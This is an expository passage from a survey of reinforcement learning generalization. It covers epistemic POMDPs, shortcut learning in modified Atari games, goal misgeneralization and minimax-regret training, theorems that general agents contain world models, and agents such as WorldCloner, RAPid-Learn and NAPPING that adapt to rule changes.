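A policy may not work in a new setting even if the agent's features contain everything the task requires. The mildest test is zero-shot transfer to a new instance of a familiar family, such as a grid with new walls. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that when an agent acts over several steps, the policy that earns the most reward on the training instances can fail badly on new ones, even if both come from the same source. In supervised learning, where a program learns to label examples, choosing the program that does best on the training examples works well as long as new examples come from the same source.

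### The zookeeper and the map

Their example is a robot that feeds otters and has to find the otter enclosure in each zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. It can also follow a hand-drawn map that shows the right enclosure unambiguously, but it has to learn to read such maps from the zoos it trains in. With few training zoos, a neural network can fit every map perfectly. Suppose that it then reads 80% of new maps correctly:

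| Strategy | Success in training zoos | Success in new zoos |
|---|---|---|
| Read the map | 100% | 80% |
| Peek through the windows | 95% | 95% |

Reinforcement learning picks the map, which gains 5 points in training and loses 15 in new zoos. The optimisation has worked correctly, because the map is the better choice in every training zoo. It would also be the better choice in new zoos for a robot that could read it. Peeking is better there only because this robot reads new maps unreliably, and with enough training zoos its accuracy might pass 95%, which would make the map the better choice again. The best policy for new zoos therefore depends on how many zoos the robot has trained in, which the reward in familiar zoos does not reflect.

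Testing on a few zoos held out of training would reveal the problem. With only two strategies to compare, it would also solve the problem, because we could pick the one that scored better. But a realistic policy makes choices like this in thousands of states, and we can't tell from a poor test score which choices to change.

### A hidden environment

Nothing in the zoo is out of sight, since the map is in front of the robot. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how maps correspond to enclosures. Ghosh and colleagues treat this ignorance as if it were a hidden part of the state. A task with hidden parts is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and they call theirs the epistemic POMDP because the hiddenness comes from the agent's limited knowledge. The construction has four steps:

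1. Before training, many MDPs are possible, and a prior distribution $P(M)$ gives each a probability.
2. Training provides evidence $D$ about how the environment behaves in the training zoos. This leaves a posterior distribution $P(M \mid D)$ over MDPs that fit the evidence but can differ about other zoos.
3. At test time, the agent faces one of these MDPs without knowing which. The epistemic POMDP represents this by drawing an MDP from the posterior at the start of each episode and keeping it until the episode ends. The agent sees the state but not the identity of the MDP.
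4. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ at test time is then its average return over the possible MDPs:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The equation holds if the true MDP comes from the prior, so it offers no guarantee for an environment that the prior leaves out.

Standard training finds the best policy for a single MDP, but that policy can do badly on average across the MDPs the agent might face. Suppose an agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or switch. It has a 99% chance of facing an MDP where switching gives a reward of 1 per step, and a 1% chance of facing one where switching gives −200. Always switching is the best policy in the first MDP, but its average reward is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per step. Choosing at random averages −0.505, and always staying averages 0.

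The policy with the best average reward may not be the best in any of the possible environments. If there are two equally likely environments, one where the left switch gives a reward of 1 and the right switch gives −2, and one where these are reversed, each switch averages −0.5. A policy without memory should therefore stay, although in each environment one of the switches would be better than staying. An agent with memory could try a switch once and then act on the result.

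### Guessing the same label again

Ghosh and colleagues ran an experiment similar to ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten labels applies. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one gives a reward of −1 and the agent must guess again for the same picture. They trained an agent with DQN on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones. When the agent's first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until time ran out.

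This behaviour follows from treating the task as an MDP. An MDP always has a best policy that depends only on the current state and involves no randomness. A wrong guess doesn't change the picture, so such a policy repeats the same answer. A frozen agent at the changed lock can get stuck on the yellow key for the same reason.

Suppose an agent has ten tries to guess a label. Its first choice is right 80% of the time, and its second choice is always right when the first is wrong. If the agent keeps repeating its first choice, it makes 0.2 × 10 = 2 wrong guesses on average. If it switches to its second choice after a wrong guess, it averages 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If an agent can't remember its earlier guesses and has no limit on tries, its best rule is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of the labels' probabilities. Here it would guess the first choice two thirds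 of the time and the second one third, and average about 0.8 wrong guesses.

The agent is certain of the label on the training pictures, so all three rules earn the same reward there. On the test pictures, DQN did worse than both a variant that guessed at random after its first error and one that worked by elimination. Elimination requires remembering which guesses have failed, which some agents learn to do when they train across many environments.

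Randomness helps a policy at some decisions and hurts it at others. Suppose a goal lies at either the far left or the far right of the bottom of a 20-level tree, with equal probability. A policy without memory should choose at random at the top and then keep turning the same way, which reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the 19 lower levels, it succeeds only about 7% of the time. Methods that add the same amount of randomness everywhere therefore don't solve the problem in general.

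### Training several policies that can disagree

Nobody can compute the full set of possible MDPs for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with a method called LEEP. They draw four overlapping random samples from the training levels and train one policy on each with PPO. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one policy gives "left" 90% and another gives "right" 90%, the combined policy goes left and right about equally often. Where all four agree, it does what they do. Training also penalizes each policy for deviating from the combined policy, since policies with nothing in common would be hard to merge into a good one.

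The LEEP experiments used Procgen, a set of games with program-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels and then played levels from the full range. On Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, LEEP beat PPO by a significant margin, and on BigFish the two tied. With only 50 training levels of Maze, the PPO agent's performance on new levels fell as training went on, and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Four separately trained policies without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so using several networks explains only part of the gain.

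Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four samples are a crude approximation. The samples also all come from the same 200 levels, so the policies are unlikely to differ in how they handle anything those levels have in common.

### Atari games made easier

New Procgen levels keep the rules of the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the rules and other features of Atari games, to test Mnih and colleagues' claim that agents must generalise past experience to new situations. Earlier tests often made games harder, so a lower score might have meant only that the new game was harder. Blüml and colleagues mostly made games easier. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in a game's memory while it runs, and provides over 224 variations of 33 games.

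Their leading example is Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent always moves its paddle towards the ball's height, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. Earlier work had found that trained agents use this to position their own paddle. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the network highlight the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent is following the ball. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should be no harder for a player who watches the ball.

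In Pong, the score runs from −21 to 21. DQN fell from 19 to −15. The other agents that work from screen images were C51, i-DQN and MDQN, which are all descendants of DQN, together with PPO and IMPALA, an algorithm with a more complex network. All had trained for 200 million frames on the original game only, and all were frozen for the test. Some of the results are as follows, with scores on the original game before the arrow and scores on the variation after it:

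| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all the cars are stationary | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes are aligned and don't move | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
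| Boxing: the player is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Ms. Pacman: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract a random player's score from the agent's and calculate the relative change. A random player scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so PPO's margin over it shrinks from 38.6 to 5.6, a drop of about 85%, compared with about 10% for IMPALA. IMPALA was the most robust of the image-based agents, and its average across the variations remained above that of expert human players. Even so, it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games used for the comparison with people, and the other algorithms lost more.

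The Pong result is strong evidence of a shortcut, a cue that merely accompanies the right action in training. Other results also show that an unfamiliar picture does not always confuse these networks. In Breakout, PPO scored slightly higher than before when all the blocks were red, but fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball were red. Some colour changes may lower scores because the PPO agent sees the screen in grey, where two colours that a person can tell apart may look the same. Kangaroo is also a special case, because the game gives points for punching monkeys. Agents learned to put this ahead of reaching the young kangaroo at the top, which follows the reward as written. But when the monkeys were removed, the agents had a clear path to the top and still scored no points.

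### The comparison with people

To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online. They analysed 128 of the 160 who completed the study, leaving out those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. Average scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and by less in two others. They fell clearly in Ms. Pacman and slightly in Bank Heist, where two police cars chased the player throughout.

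The study supports the claim that most of the variations are no harder, but it is weaker as a comparison of adaptability. The agents were frozen, whereas people could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation. People also always played the variation last, when they had had the most practice, and they started from much lower scores. In Boxing, PPO's score collapsed to −1, the same score people got.

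Agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen lost less performance than those that work from raw images. Changes of colour hardly affected them, and two versions that see only masks of the objects still scored 12 against the lazy Pong opponent. SCoBots, which turn the positions and relations of objects into decision trees, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But both mask-based agents scored 0 in Freeway once the cars had stopped. Their policies still depended on how the cars moved, even though the masks identified the cars as objects.

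*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, suggests that these results are not specific to the original software. The team rewrote the games so that researchers can edit the rules directly, for instance to move the ladders in Kangaroo or turn a bonus into a penalty. They trained new PPO agents on 15 unmodified games and tested them on a wider range of changes. Performance again usually fell and rarely improved. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, agents found the same shortcuts in the rewritten games as in the originals.

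### What one game can teach

Every agent in these tests had trained on a single game. In Pong, against an opponent that follows a fixed rule, watching the opponent's paddle leads to nearly the same actions as watching the ball. Training therefore leaves open which cue will stay reliable, which is the kind of uncertainty the epistemic POMDP describes. People, by contrast, came to Pong with years of experience with balls, and to Freeway already knowing what a parked car is. The tests therefore show how little an agent learns about a game's variations by training on that game alone, rather than a limit on what reinforcement learning could achieve with broader training.

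The reply is fair, and a remedy follows from it. An agent trained against opponents that sometimes stand still has to learn to follow the ball. This works for changes the designer thinks to include, but no set of training games includes every possible change. Blüml and colleagues see a related danger that developers will build agents to do well on the particular variations in their benchmark.

Broad training can also leave a shortcut in place if it never varies the feature the shortcut depends on. This happened in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a coin. The training levels differed widely, but the coin was always at the far right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, originally titled *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) tested the agent with the coin moved elsewhere. The agent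 still handled the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The Pong agent loses its skill and misses the ball, a failure that *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent keeps its skill but uses it to reach the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently advances some goal in the new setting, but not the intended one.

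The remedy for a failure depends on its cause. If an agent that plans with a world model and a learned estimate of reward fails because it predicts the results of its actions badly, a better world model should help. If its estimate of reward is wrong, a better world model may make matters worse, because the agent will plan more effectively for the wrong goal.

The boundary between losing a skill and pursuing the wrong goal is less sharp than the examples suggest. An agent that repeatedly carries the yellow key to the changed lock may have lost the skill of opening doors, or it may be competently pursuing the goal of bringing yellow keys to doors. The 2022 definition counts a failure as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour is better explained as directed at a goal than as undirected. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026)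 points out that the 2022 definition does not formally specify what counts as low reward.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that more varied training can reduce the problem, because the agent learns to distinguish the reward from whatever used to accompany it. How much variety is enough depends on the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top left-hand corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then scores at most 0.01 below the best policy on average. If training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best, it may well stop at this one. In a new setting where the cheese is elsewhere in 99% of mazes, the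 same policy fails almost every time.

Their theorem generalises this example by showing that if the share of revealing levels in training is no larger than the permitted error, some approximately optimal policy pursues the wrong goal. It does not show how often training will produce such a policy.

They propose minimising the worst-case regret instead, where regret is the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the policy's own return. A second program searches for mazes in which the mouse's regret is high and adds them to the mouse's training. A mouse that heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more and more of those mazes until it learns to look for the cheese. If the mouse can tell which maze it is in, some policy has zero regret in every maze. Then any policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest possible is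 also within 0.02 of the best return, whatever the mix of mazes.

In experiments with generated grid worlds, ordinary training on random levels produced goal misgeneralization. Methods based on regret produced it less often, although they did not always find the policy the theory describes. The guarantee also assumes that the training program can produce levels that reveal the misgeneralization and that the reward is correct in them. It covers any mix of levels within the space the designer specified, so it would apply to a maze with cheese in an unusual place but not to one with new rules.

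### Fixed strategies without any training

Shortcuts are a product of learning, but a strategy that nobody trained can also depend on rules that later change. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* tested hand-written strategies for two games and kept them fixed while the rules changed. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Under the normal rules, each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player nothing. Thirty strategies played one another under these payoffs and under 20 altered sets. (The Prisoner's Dilemma is not itself a zero-sum game, so the study converts results into tournament scores in which one player's gain is the other's loss, with 0.5 as an even result.)

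The changes had very different effects. Multiplying every payoff by 100 altered nothing, as expected. Another change gave 15,200 points to a player who cooperated while the other defected, and 1,110 points to the defector, which favoured the strategies that cooperated most. Across all 20 changes, 27 of the 30 strategies had average scores that differed from their originals at the 99% confidence level. The scores of the strategies that always cooperated or always defected ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65.

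Tit-for-Tat, which copies its opponent's last move, stayed much steadier, probably because copying keeps the two players' totals close under almost any payoffs. When the opponent gains by defecting against a cooperator, Tit-for-Tat soon does the same to it. The strategy is fixed, but its actions depend on what has just happened.

The other game was two-player poker, with ten strategies and five rule changes. Exchanging the players' hands before the showdown had the largest effect, followed by limiting players to going all-in or folding after the first shared cards. Changing the ranking of hands or of individual cards mattered less. The strategy with the highest average score under the changed rules chose its actions at random. It ignores its cards, so a new ranking doesn't change how it plays. But the score depends on strength as well as steadiness, and the random strategy already beat the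 two most elaborate strategies under the original rules.

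## World models and the knowledge that adaptation requires

When the world changes, an agent with a world model can in principle correct the one prediction that failed and use the rest of the model to work out new behaviour, whereas a fixed policy contains no separate rule for the agent to correct.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes its use for learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a policy can implicitly contain a model of the world. An agent whose model predicts the results of its actions can plan by comparing predicted futures before each decision, or train a policy on simulated experience.

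### Practising inside a model

Dreamer is a line of agents that practise in this way. Balloch describes the model's parts and its training. As the agent acts in the real environment, it stores what it observes, does and receives. An encoder turns each observation into a code $z_t$, which has a random element, and a recurrent network keeps a running summary $h_t$ of what came before. From $z_t$ and $h_t$ together, the model predicts the observation, the reward and the discount, which shows whether the episode goes on. Training minimises

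$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rew}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} \Big]$$

The first three terms penalise errors in those three predictions. The last penalises the difference between the code the model predicts from its summary and the code it computes after receiving the new observation.

That last term trains the model to predict the next code without seeing the next image, which makes practice possible. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for a short sequence, a process researchers call imagination. DreamerV2, the version in the experiments below, trains its policy only on imagined sequences, so real experience affects the policy only through the model.

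### Why a repair could stay local

If the model of the grid were a table with one entry for each state and action, the agent could correct the few entries that concern the lock and then practise the new route in simulation.

Balloch explains that each neuron in a neural network typically takes part in several unrelated concepts, so a training step that corrects one prediction also shifts others that were right. Balloch gives the example of a drone that has learned to follow cars along roads. Retraining it to follow other drones, which don't follow roads, will probably erode what it has learned about roads. If its next job is to follow drones that inspect infrastructure, it will have to learn about roads again. Dreamer's training includes a constraint meant to keep features separate, but earlier work found that such constraints rarely help across a broad range of problems.

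### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

A model-free agent such as DQN is not trained to learn transition probabilities, but it might learn them as a side effect of becoming good at its tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned these probabilities. Anyone who can observe such an agent's choices between goals can calculate the probabilities from them.

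The theorem assumes an MDP with no fixed reward, finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, the agent sees the whole state, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an extra input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a sequence could be to reach the door, try the key and find the door open on the next step. The goal's depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

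The agent need not be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must satisfy

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

To see how choices reveal probabilities, imagine a sticky lock that opens on each attempt with an unknown probability $p$ and then locks itself again. An observer gives the agent a goal with two alternatives, covering ten attempts. Either the agent turns left first and the lock then opens at most $r$ times, or it turns right first and the lock opens more than $r$ times. The agent cannot influence the lock, so it should bet on the likelier outcome, and its first turn reveals the bet. If $p$ is 0.7, the best choices are as follows:

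| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The switch between 6 and 7 puts $p$ between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range, while an imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens it. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

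$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, goals of depth 101 and $\delta = 0.2$, the error is at most 0.08. Even a weak agent must be fairly accurate if its goals are long. If it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 501, the error is still at most 0.1. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. At depth 501 with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound for a transition of probability 0.01 is about 0.007, two thirds of the probability itself, so the agent may have learned little about that transition.

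An agent that looks only one step ahead does not need to know exact transition probabilities. To choose the key more likely to open a door on the next step, for example, it only needs to know which key is better, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for all such one-step goals whatever the value of a given transition probability, so that value cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

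They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to any of them. Even so, the recovered model's average error was low and fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their result is strong, but it does not cover agents with a single goal, such as a DQN agent trained on Pong. The theorem also shows only that a general agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

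*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random. For these agents, $\delta$ must meet a stricter condition and be below 1/2. In the sticky lock example, an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives succeeds half the time whatever $p$ is. Since no agent can succeed with probability above 1, an agent that knows nothing about $p$ can meet the performance requirement on these goals with $\delta = 1/2$. Randomness also loosens the bound. For goals of depth 201, $\delta = 0.2$ and a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.087, compared with 0.056 for an agent that never randomises.

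Cifuentes also proved the result for less capable agents. The goal with ten attempts is a choice among 1,024 sequences, one for each order of successes and failures. The new proof only requires the agent to handle goals that combine two sequences, but it still assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed.

### Why changed worlds require causal knowledge

These two theorems are about new goals in an unchanged world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already proved a result about changes to the world itself: an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents which variables influence which and how strongly. A causal model predicts what will happen if someone intervenes to change a variable, as well as which values tend to occur together.

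Suppose an agent looks at a barometer and bets on whether there will be a storm, with one point for a correct bet. Storms come on 30% of days, and the needle is low on 90% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones. When the needle is low, the chance of a storm is 0.27/0.34, or 79%, so the agent should bet on a storm. Then someone glues the needle at "low". Because the weather moves the needle, gluing it doesn't affect the weather. The chance of a storm is now 30% whenever the agent looks, so it should bet on calm. If the needle controlled the weather instead, the agent should keep betting on storms. Past records of needle and weather are equally consistent with either direction of cause, so an agent that bets correctly after the change must have information beyond those records.

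In the proof, an observer infers this knowledge from the agent's choices, much as in the lock example. Suppose that, with the needle stuck, someone could also force a storm on a random fraction $q$ of days. The best bet switches from calm to storm when $0.3 + 0.7q$ passes 0.5, at $q \approx 0.29$. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the original 30%. Richens and Everitt showed that an observer who knows the best decisions under all mixtures of such interventions can recover the causal links and probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff. Exceptions require finely tuned probabilities. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak links. When the regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions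 after such changes.

The theorem applies only where the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as in betting on the weather or labelling pictures, so it excludes ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, in which actions change the state. It also leaves out changes to the set of variables, which Richens and Everitt say do not fit naturally into their account of interventions. Such changes may matter most in an open world, for example when a new kind of object appears and the model has no variable for it.

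Together, the results suggest that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to new goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue any goal in an unchanged world if it knows how the needle and the weather will change together from one moment to the next. It can know this without knowing which of the two causes the other to change.

### Knowing the rules and revising them

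None of these theorems shows that an agent can revise its model when the rules change. Suppose a general agent has mastered the grid with the yellow lock, its policy is then frozen, and the lock changes. An observer who repeats the questions gets the same answers as before and recovers the probabilities of the old lock. The agent now fails at goals beyond the door and no longer meets the theorem's condition. The causal theorem assumes that the agent makes a good decision for each change when it knows which change has occurred. It does not cover how the agent finds out or how much experience it needs.

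The theorems do constrain the end result of adaptation. If an agent regains its ability to pursue long and varied goals after the lock changes, and the new rules then stay fixed, its policy must contain the new probabilities. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that cannot learn an adequate model in advance will have to learn some of it while acting, at a pace limited by how fast it can interact with the environment.

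### WorldCloner rewrites its rules

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, an agent whose world model can change after a single observation. Its policy is a neural network trained with PPO, but its world model is a list of rules. Each rule has an action, an effect and conditions on the state, such as "the agent is at square (3, 5), carries the yellow key, and the door is locked". The conditions specify ranges for numerical variables and sets of allowed values for categorical ones.

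After each step, the rule learner compares what happened with the rules it has:

- If a rule predicted the effect correctly, nothing changes.
- If a rule has the right action and effect but its conditions don't cover this state, the learner widens them.
- If a rule covers the state and action but predicts the wrong effect, the learner splits its conditions to leave this case out.
- If no rule fits, the learner adds one that describes exactly this case.

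Once the policy and rules have settled, both stop learning, and the agent watches for violations. Two failures of the same rule in a row count as a novelty, as do repeated failed predictions in the same state. When the lock changes, the following happens:

1. The agent carries the yellow key to the door as usual and tries to unlock it. The rule predicts that the door will unlock, but nothing happens. A second failure switches learning back on.
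2. The learner splits the unlocking rule to exclude the failed case. The rule covered only the yellow key, so nothing is left of it and the learner deletes it. A new rule records that the yellow key has no effect.
3. The policy now practises in a model in which nothing opens the door. The value of standing in front of the door falls, and the agent starts to try other things.
4. Eventually it arrives with the blue key and the door unlocks. No rule fits, so the learner adds one.
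5. The model again contains a way to the goal, and the policy practises the new route.

The rules about walls, movement and picking things up stay the same throughout. The policy trains on 60% real and 40% imagined experience to guard against errors in the rules. When the imagined share was larger, the agent didn't recover fully.

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with plain PPO and with DreamerV2 on eight-by-eight grids. The table gives the number of real steps each agent took to get within 5% of its final performance, averaged over three runs:

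| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

Both agents with world models beat PPO on the new key, and DreamerV2 needed fewer environment steps than WorldCloner. But DreamerV2 made 382 million policy updates, compared with 1.63 million for WorldCloner. WorldCloner therefore needs far less computation, while DreamerV2 would suit a robot that has to learn from few real steps. The smaller differences in the table don't mean much, because there were only three runs and they varied widely. The absolute numbers also depend on the set-up, since PPO needed only about 300,000 steps to adapt to a change of key in the original NovGrid test.

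More surprisingly, the quick repair achieved little. WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, and in an empty grid it learned nearly perfect rules in about 2,000 steps, but it took almost a million steps to adapt to the new key. It must have spent most of those steps finding the blue key and retraining the policy. In some runs, both WorldCloner and DreamerV2 found the new solution early but could not settle on it consistently.

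After the lava became harmless, DreamerV2's model went on predicting that it was deadly, so the agent kept taking the long way round and never got the evidence that would have corrected the model. Balloch and colleagues gave it 2.5 million steps in several runs, with the same result. PPO and WorldCloner did find the shortcut through small variations in their behaviour, but both took over 25,000 steps to react at all. An agent can correct only the predictions it tests, so how it explores matters as much as its model.

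### RAPid-Learn relearns one step of a plan

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) starts with a planner instead of a trained policy. In its Minecraft-inspired world, the agent has to make a pogo stick. The planner has a set of operations, such as breaking a tree or extracting rubber, with the conditions and effects of each, and chains them into a plan. If an operation doesn't have its expected effect, the agent starts a reinforcement learner for that step alone.

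In one test, the agent can no longer get rubber from ordinary trees. A new kind of tree appears, and the agent has to stand one block away from it, place a tap in between and extract the rubber. The planner follows the plan until a step fails, and then the learner takes over. The learner gets a reward of 1,000 for reaching a state from which the planner can complete the task, −350 if it achieves the step's effect but has made the task impossible, and −1 for every other step. The learner starts some attempts next to the new object and favours new actions and the failed operation when exploring. The agent then stores the learned skill, uses it whenever that operation fails again, and returns to the plan.

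Goel and colleagues compared the method with two ways of reusing a fully trained network. "Actor-critic transfer" keeps the old policy and value function, and "policy reuse" keeps only the policy. Both networks had spare inputs and outputs for the new objects and actions. The results are steps needed to adapt, with the success rate afterwards in brackets:

| Change | RAPid-Learn | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
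|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 (95%) | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Breaking trees requires an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 (95%) | 98,000 (90%) | 557,000 (92%) |
| The crafting table is on fire and the agent must find water | 8,610 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) | 790,000 (94%) |
| Both axe and water needed, but already in the inventory | 4,020 (97%) | 176,000 (93%) | 808,000 (92%) |
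| The agent must scrape planks off trees instead of breaking them | 6,820 (86%) | 68,600 (93%) | 193,000 (94%) |

Where the other methods converged, RAPid-Learn adapted in 10 to 44 times fewer steps than the better of them. These figures are for one of its three versions. In the last test, a version with ordinary random exploration did better than that one, with 1,720 steps and 96% success. Much of the advantage comes from the planner, which can already handle the rest of the task and leaves the learner a short problem with a clear target. The comparison is therefore good evidence for confining learning to the broken step, but weaker evidence for the agent's particular method of exploration.

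The method responds only when a plan fails, so it would miss a new and easier way to make the pogo stick. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it also assumes that the goal is fixed and that the planner can always find a plan.

### NAPPING overrides a policy where it fails

In *Rapid Open-World Adaptation by Adaptation Principles Learning*, Xue, Nikonova and colleagues (2023) adapt an agent without a world model. Their method, NAPPING, keeps a trained policy frozen and overrides it only in situations where its actions have started to fail.

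In one example, a car's brakes weaken. Its old policy accelerates when a slow vehicle is still far ahead, and now the car can't stop in time. A scoring function written by the designer grades the result of each action. When a grade falls below a threshold, NAPPING marks the current state in the network's feature space. It first assumes that the failed action is wrong wherever the old policy would have chosen it, and tries the alternatives there one by one until one scores well. If the replacement later fails somewhere, NAPPING marks that state too and divides the region, assigning each state to the nearest mark. The car thus learns to brake earlier behind slow traffic and drives as before everywhere else.

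Xue and colleagues tested this in four settings:

- **CartPole**, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. They changed gravity, masses, pole length and pushing force to between a tenth and ten times their normal values, in 5,000 trials for each agent. With NAPPING, a PPO agent got back to the maximum median score of 200 in under ten episodes. Agents that kept training in the usual way showed no adaptation in the 40 episodes available.
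- **MountainCar**, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. NAPPING cut the number of failed tasks by 71% for a DQN agent and by 59% for a PPO agent that had been poor to begin with.
- **CrossRoad**, where the agent crosses eight lanes of traffic. After changes to the cars' speeds, directions and order, NAPPING agents succeeded about half the time, while the others learned nothing useful.
- **Angry Birds**, where the agent shoots birds at pigs. Over seven novelties from a 2022 competition, the pass rate fell from just above 90% to below 40% and then recovered to around 80%. The competition's winner that year, a planning agent called OpenMIND, did worse overall but better on two of the novelties.

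Tens of episodes are far less experience than the WorldCloner experiments used, but the problems were also easier because a bad action usually showed its effect quickly, which made the score for the latest step a good guide. The changed lock would probably defeat NAPPING in its present form, because the mistake is picking up the yellow key many steps before reaching the door. Nothing about that step looks bad at the time, and once the key fails, no other action at that spot opens the door. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores an action's long-run value. The method also needs a list of separate actions to try, so for Angry Birds they reduced aiming to a choice of target, a high or low shot and one of seven offsets.

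### What the designer has to supply

A common objection to such systems is that people have already done the hard work of deciding how to describe the world. The MiniGrid software that runs the grid gives WorldCloner the type, colour and position of every object, what the agent is carrying, and whether each door is locked, so WorldCloner does not have to extract its rules from images. Its rules can mention only these features. If a door's lock came to depend on the time of day, no rule could express this, and the learner would keep rewriting rules without finding the pattern. Balloch concedes that WorldCloner works only in discrete, deterministic worlds with structured features, and that a machine with complex continuous motion would probably need very many rules.

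Balloch addressed this by moving the vocabulary inside a Dreamer-style network. One layer must represent named concepts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave, and an extra slot holds whatever the names don't cover. A penalty keeps the slot's contents distinct from the concepts. On recordings of robot tasks, the layer recognised the concepts with 92% mean accuracy. People still have to choose and label the concepts, but the network can now recognise them in images and is not limited to them.

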